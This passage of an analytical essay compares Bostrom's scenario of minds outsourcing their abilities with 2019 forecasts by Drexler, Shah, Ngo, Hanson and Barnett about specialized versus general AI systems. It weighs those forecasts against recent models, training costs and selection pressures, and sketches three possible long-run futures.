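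Specialists that work well may also be missing because nobody published them. A bank that trained a good fraud detector on its own transactions would have little reason to release it, and publishing the details could help criminals. Small specialized models should do best in search and recommendation, where systems must answer huge numbers of queries quickly, but much of that work stays inside companies. Published accounts of specialists often come from the people who built them, who have a reason to report a win. Failures also go unpublished, since a startup that drops its specialized model after a new general model overtakes it is unlikely to write a paper about it. We therefore can't estimate how often specialists succeed by counting published wins.

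## From market success to long-run selection

Even a complete count of wins and losses would cover only what developers have built and buyers have chosen over a few years. Bostrom asks about a much longer competition among digital minds that could copy themselves and trade abilities.

### Bostrom's mindless outsourcers

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) imagines that people learn to *upload* minds by scanning a brain in great detail and running it as a computer program. Some uploads make many copies of themselves. Later, researchers work out how to separate individual mental abilities, or modules, and connect them to modules from other uploads. A module that follows a common standard can work with more of the others and so earns more, which pushes modules toward a few standards.

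Uploads can then stop maintaining abilities that others provide more cheaply. An upload might rent an arithmetic module when it has accounts to do, hire a language module to put its thoughts into words, and eventually pay an executive module to read its goals and manage its affairs. Bostrom compares uploads that keep these abilities to people who knit their own cardigans. Such uploads may enjoy doing the work themselves, but they are less efficient, and over time those that outsource outcompete them. The less efficient uploads might die out or survive as an ever smaller share of the population.

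Bostrom cautions that a mathematics module might work well only if it is tailored to a particular language module, and both of them to a particular executive module. Standard parts would then be nearly useless, and the most efficient unit could be a bundle of abilities about as broad as a human mind.

He saw no compelling reason to be confident of this, because human minds may be efficient only given the limits of human brains. Nobody can copy one part of a brain or send signals between two brains at high speed, and evolution had only neurons to build with. Software doesn't have these limits. The best arrangement for software might be a single module, a vast colony of modules, or something as complex as a person but structured completely differently.

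Bostrom feared that such a world could be richer and more intricate than ours and still contain no one whose welfare matters. He calls this "an uninhabited society". The loss would be that nobody is left to benefit from the wealth. Replacing biological people with machines need not cause that loss, since he thinks a machine's welfare could matter just as much. He doesn't predict an uninhabited society, but offers the possibility as a reason to doubt that evolution will keep moving in a good direction.

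### What forecasters expected in 2019

We can't test the scenario yet because nobody can upload a mind. But in 2019 several writers argued over a similar question about AI systems that people might build, and we can compare their forecasts with what happened.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) expected something close to a market in modules. His basic unit is a *service*, an AI system that does a bounded task, such as translating a sentence, with limited time and resources. No single service would do everything, but some would develop new ones, so the whole collection could take on any task. Drexler called this Comprehensive AI Services.

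He also suggested a way to match requests with services. Software would represent each task as a list of numbers, with similar tasks close together, and send each request to the nearest service. If no existing service was close enough, a development service would train a new system for the task.

Drexler argued mainly from the way people divide work. Chemists and financial managers can train separately because their knowledge overlaps little, and he thought the same would hold for machines. He described generality as a challenge rather than a default, and found it implausible that training a single system by reinforcement learning was the best way to get both witty conversation and skillful driving.

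Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, disagreed in a 2019 summary also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*. He expected services to come first, because structured systems tend to be available sooner and need less computation. But he thought deep learning had shown that *end-to-end* training, in which one network learns the whole path from input to output, beats a system that people have divided into parts. Once developers could build a single general agent, he expected it to outperform the services at most tasks.

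Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, gave more specific reasons for the same view. He argued that many jobs don't divide cleanly. To write his response, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went, and he couldn't see how separate services would share that impression. People also use the same mental faculties for most of what they do, and if many services needed the same faculties, it would probably be more efficient to combine them. Ngo accepted that an advanced system might have modules, but he doubted that modules with roles and interfaces designed by people could compete with ones the system had learned for itself.

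### How the 2019 forecasts have done

Shah's best evidence comes from the programming contests, where OpenAI's general model o3 outscored an earlier system that relied on a long hand-built procedure. But his argument has a gap, because training can be end-to-end without being general. AlphaFold 2 is one network trained to go from aligned sequences to a finished structure, and it only predicts protein structures. Drexler argued similarly in 2019 that end-to-end training was compatible with a world of separate services. The success of end-to-end training, like Sutton's bitter lesson, counts against hand-built pipelines, but it doesn't show how many jobs one network should do.

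Ngo's argument about shared faculties has held up better. Broad pretraining helps with nearly every task that involves text or code, and Kimi K3.1 Pro kept most of its hacking ability without the material on hacking. His point about dividing work fits the comparison in which teams of agents did worse than a single agent when each step depended on the last.

Drexler was most clearly wrong about the need for separate systems. One model now writes programs, proves theorems and translates, and does all three well. He was half right about learning in parallel. DeepSeek trains specialists separately, as he would have expected, but then merges them into one model. A chemist and a financier can't merge their brains, so the human division of labor is a poor guide to machine learning.

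He was right that a system with a narrow task can benefit from very broad knowledge, though this argument attracted less attention at the time. He suggested that a translation system might improve by learning psychology, history and chemistry. TranslateGemma, a general model tuned for translation, fits that description well.

Drexler and Shah both expected services to arrive before a powerful general system, and Ngo was broadly sympathetic to the idea. He suggested that a network might learn to imitate lawyers from court documents without learning to reason generally. Specialized systems did come first in chess, translation and protein prediction. For much other work with text, general models came first, and developers then adapted them for specialized tasks.

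### Firms that make and firms that buy

The economist Robin Hanson thought Drexler's critics were neglecting what economists know about a similar problem. In *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), he compares an AI system that does many tasks with a large firm. Marx and Engels expected capitalism to produce a few giant monopolies, and most scholars now think that even unregulated firms would not grow that large. A firm tends to make something itself if the work needs tight coordination with its main decisions, or if it is hard to write a useful contract with an outside supplier. Otherwise buying is usually more efficient. (Bostrom had also pointed to this literature, which goes back to a 1937 paper by Ronald Coase, but he did not apply it.)

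This is more an explanation of the record than a forecast, and it explains several cases well. Claude outsourced protein structure prediction to ESMFold2, which was simple because ESMFold2 needs only a sequence to return a structure and a score, regardless of how Claude will use them. DeepSeek-V4 writes its own search queries rather than outsourcing them because a good query depends on the whole conversation.

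Hanson did make one prediction that we can check, which is that systems of much greater ability and scope would need a lot more internal structure. Today's leading models do have routers, experts and access to outside programs. But most of that structure doesn't follow the boundaries between tasks, since the experts in a mixture-of-experts model rarely correspond to subjects. Hanson's comparison with firms works better for the tools a model uses than for its internal structure.

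### The cost of starting from scratch

Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, argued in 2023 that Drexler had missed the importance of foundation models in his report. Drexler published it about a month before OpenAI released the first paper on GPT-2, so the omission is understandable. Barnett read the report as implying that developers would train a new model from scratch for every task, an approach that makes sense only if training is cheap.

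In his example, which uses invented numbers, training a model from scratch for any one task costs $1 trillion. A developer can instead spend $999 billion on a general base and then $1 billion to adapt it to each task.

| Number of tasks | Separate models | General base, then adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| 2 | $2 trillion | $1.001 trillion |
| 10 | $10 trillion | $1.009 trillion |
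| 100 | $100 trillion | $1.099 trillion |

For ten tasks, the base saves almost $9 trillion. The result depends on how much the base reduces the cost of each task. If $B$ is the cost of the base, $F$ the cost of a model trained from scratch, $f$ the cost of adaptation and $k$ the number of tasks, the base is cheaper when

$$B + kf < kF, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad F - f > \frac{B}{k}$$

With ten tasks, the base is worthwhile if it saves more than $99.9 billion on each. Adaptation could cost as much as $900 billion per task and the developer would still save money overall. If the tasks had nothing in common with the base, adaptation would cost the full $1 trillion and the developer would have wasted the $999 billion spent on the base.

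Most of the record fits Barnett's argument. Mansuri and colleagues adapted a general model to head-scan reports for about $6, including the labels, and nobody could train a comparable model from scratch for that amount. Protein prediction and chess are closer to the case where the tasks have little in common with the base model. A developer who started with a model of ordinary text would still have to pay for almost everything that makes AlphaFold or Stockfish good.

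Barnett expected automation to spread quickly across many tasks once a good base existed, instead of task by task. He also expected only a few companies to supply the bases, because of the cost. General models did improve at many kinds of work at about the same time, and a large share of the tuned specialists in these cases come from a few families, such as Gemma, Llama and Qwen. But he also thought a developer whose model was 100 times behind the leader's in scale would have almost no market share. That seems too strong, since people still build useful specialists from models with a few billion weights or fewer.

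He did not expect specialized models to disappear. A general model costs more to run, so a company would adapt the base model to a task and then compress it as far as the task allows. Running a large company might use all of a model's generality, while acceptable translation would need far less. The distilled models have largely matched this prediction.

### Drexler's second look

Drexler reviewed his own report in 2023 and concluded that its abstract model still fit well, even though language models were nothing like what he had anticipated. He had imagined specialized systems providing specialized services, but a single language model could translate, summarize, write code and answer medical questions. General ability made such a model easier to adapt to a particular job, and he took that as support for his view.

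He also now thought language models had weakened, significantly though not decisively, his earlier argument that combining many functions in a single agent would add complexity for little benefit.

The revised view is harder to test than the 2019 version because it rules out less. If a general model counts as a separate service each time someone gives it a different job, even a world with only one AI model could be a world of services. But Drexler also made a new, testable forecast that leading general-purpose systems would use several models even for language work, and that a versatile model would interpret people's requests and coordinate the others.

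The second half of that forecast closely describes Claude's protein-design project. The first half has been less accurate. OpenAI cut back GPT-5's automatic routing within months, and Alibaba and DeepSeek have each combined fast and reasoning modes in one model. Combining models has been most useful where one of them handles something other than language.

### Selection by developers and buyers

These forecasts are about what people would build. Applying them to Bostrom's question requires assuming that whatever wins in today's market would also win among minds competing on their own behalf. Several steps in that inference are weak.

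Developers decide which models to train next, and buyers decide which ones to pay for. Drexler contrasts AI systems, which succeed by being fit for a purpose someone else has chosen, with organisms, which succeed by reproducing. He notes that even a training algorithm's survival depends on developers' approval, which is based partly on how novel and promising the algorithm looks.

Selection by people can produce traits very different from those a species would need to survive alone. The blog post *The Future of Human Evolution, The Modern Chicken Evolution* (2019) compares Bostrom's scenario with modern chickens. There are billions of chickens because people want meat and eggs, and a commercially successful breed might not last a year in the wild. Similarly, a model could be popular because it suits its owners, even if its abilities are not arranged in the most efficient way.

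Developers' plans also affect which skills they give their models. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that AI companies once set themselves apart by seeking general intelligence but have converged on the narrower goal of making models good at coding and AI research. If so, the skills of current models partly reflect developers' beliefs about how to make the next ones. Among buyers, a company may prefer one general model because it means one contract and one security review, while a hospital may prefer a specialized model because it can keep the same version for years. Hanson lists similar influences on the size of firms, such as taxes on trade between companies and the fixed cost of complying with regulations. These influences have little to do with whether a mind would gain by giving up an ability such as arithmetic.

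Bostrom's upload benefits from outsourcing arithmetic because it no longer has to maintain its own arithmetic module. Claude, however, keeps all its abilities when it uses Lean or ESMFold2. Dropping one might save very little, since abilities in a neural network are hard to separate, as Michaud and colleagues found with Python. So using tools doesn't necessarily lead a model to lose its own skills, at least with current designs.

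### How strong selection would have to be

Bostrom's scenario needs strong selection as well as the right kind. Uploads could copy themselves almost instantly, so he expects their numbers to grow faster than the economy unless something restrains them. Average income would then fall toward the minimum an upload needs to keep running, and even a small inefficiency could be fatal. A software company today faces much weaker selection, because it can sell an inefficient product for years if customers like it or investors are patient.

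A small growth advantage produces a large majority much sooner when copying is fast. Suppose two kinds of mind start in equal numbers and one grows 1% faster per generation. After 500 generations, the faster kind outnumbers the slower by $1.01^{500}$, or about 145 to 1. That takes five centuries if a generation lasts a year, but only about 16 months if it lasts a day.

The calculation assumes that the same kind of mind keeps its advantage throughout. If the advantage shifted to the other kind after 250 generations, the two would be back to equal numbers after 500. In machine learning the advantage has shifted several times in a few years, as when GPT-4 overtook BloombergGPT and small distilled models then took over some narrow jobs. Hanson similarly points out that many kinds of system have become more integrated or less integrated over time, and that we have learned little from those changes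 about any overall trend.

Bostrom argues that laws and institutions also partly determine which kinds of mind are fit. A government could tax minds that outsource their abilities and subsidize those that keep them together, but he thinks this would work in the long run only if no rival power could gain by refusing to do the same. Today's market therefore can't show what would happen under unrestricted competition, which may never occur.

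### What depends on present technology

Bostrom warned that the design of human minds might be best only for brains. Current AI designs might likewise be best only for current hardware and data. Processors work most efficiently when they run one large model for many customers at once, which favors generalists. Broad training data is cheap because text on the web covers thousands of subjects. With different hardware, or with good simulators for many more fields, specialists might gain the most. Even without new hardware, prices can change whether generalists or specialists have the advantage, as in the break-even calculation for distilled models.

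The cheapest design to train may also differ from the cheapest to run. In Barnett's example, training a general base for ten tasks saves $8.991 trillion compared with training separate models. If a company then used the general model directly for all ten tasks, and each query cost one cent more than with the separate models, the extra cost would cancel the saving after about 899 trillion queries. Eight billion people making 100 queries a day each would reach that total in about three years.

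The company could avoid the choice by training the base once and distilling small specialists from it. But the example shows why the clearest finding in the record, that broad pretraining helps, may not carry over to Bostrom's question. If the tasks stayed the same for centuries, training would be a one-time expense and almost all of the cost would come from running the minds, which would favor the ones that are cheapest to run. If the tasks kept changing, the minds would have to keep learning, and sharing what they learned would stay valuable.

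Two specialists tuned from Gemma have a common origin, but they learn and run separately, so sharing a base doesn't make them a single mind. Their shared origin still matters because, as Barnett points out, a flaw in the base may pass to every model built from it. But Bostrom's scenario is about which abilities work together while a mind is running, and those abilities could be highly fragmented even in a world full of models built from Gemma.

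### Whether tailoring will stay expensive

Whether Bostrom's proviso holds depends on how much work it takes to fit modules together. The evidence so far is mixed. Inside a network, the parts must be closely matched. An expert from a mixture-of-experts model can't work alone, and the most successful method of merging specialists required them to share a base model.

Complete systems are often easy to fit together. Claude could use Lean and ESMFold2, which were not designed for it, because it can write code and read the results. Text and code already work like the common standards that Bostrom imagined. But they are slow compared with the numbers that pass between layers of a network, and a model can't always put everything relevant into words. FlexOlmo comes closer to a standard for internal parts, since separate organizations can train experts that fit the same frozen model.

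Both kinds of connection could become easier to build once AI systems design them. If every pair among 100 modules needs a custom interface, that makes $100 \times 99 / 2 = 4{,}950$ interfaces, whereas a common standard needs only 100, one for each module. While people do the work, that difference strongly favors either a standard or a single integrated system. If an AI system could build a good custom interface using almost no resources, building 4,950 would be practical, and modules could be both specialized and well fitted to each other. Bostrom's reason for thinking that human-sized bundles might survive would then be much weaker.

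Interfaces that are easy to build might instead lead to more integration. Ngo expected learned interfaces to outperform human-designed ones, and developers usually get learned interfaces by training all the parts together, which makes the parts too interdependent to sell separately. Peter McCluskey, whom Hanson quotes, suggests that modularity matters less in machine learning than in ordinary software. Programmers divide software into modules largely so that they can understand and repair it. An AI system that could follow a much more tangled design would have less need for modules.

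### Three futures that fit the record

The evidence is consistent with at least three long-run outcomes, and different fields could end up with different ones.

In one possible future, a few integrated generalists do nearly everything. DeepSeek's merging of specialists points this way, as does the finding by Cui and colleagues that the gap between specialists and a generalist shrinks as capacity grows. This future would become more likely if that gap closed completely in comparisons with equal data and training, or if general models matched AlphaFold and Stockfish at a similar cost per answer without running any specialized program. If matching them cost a thousand times as much, buyers would keep the specialists. Minds in this future would do their own arithmetic, and they would outcompete the minds Bostrom describes, which outsource such tasks.

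Another possibility is a general core that relies on narrow tools, as in the protein-design project. The best evidence for it would be general models that continue to use tools for jobs they have learned to do themselves, because the tools are faster or easier to check. If each new core model were smaller, storing less knowledge and looking up more while doing the same work, abilities would be moving out of the core one at a time. Bostrom's scenario is the extreme version, in which decisions eventually move out of the core as well. If the core kept growing along with its tools, that would suggest the tools were adding to its abilities rather than replacing them.

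In the remaining possible future, many specialists descend from a few common base models. Companies already build such specialists for large volumes of repetitive work. It would be evidence for this outcome if they spread into less routine jobs, especially if they kept an advantage over general models of the same age that cost the same to run. It would also be evidence if DeepSeek or its competitors stopped merging their specialists and sold them separately.

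This future would still need someone to train the base models. A world of specialists that no longer needed generalists would be much closer to what Bostrom described. Showing that such a world is possible would require a group of specialists to keep improving and take on new kinds of work for several generations, without anyone training a new general model for them to learn from.
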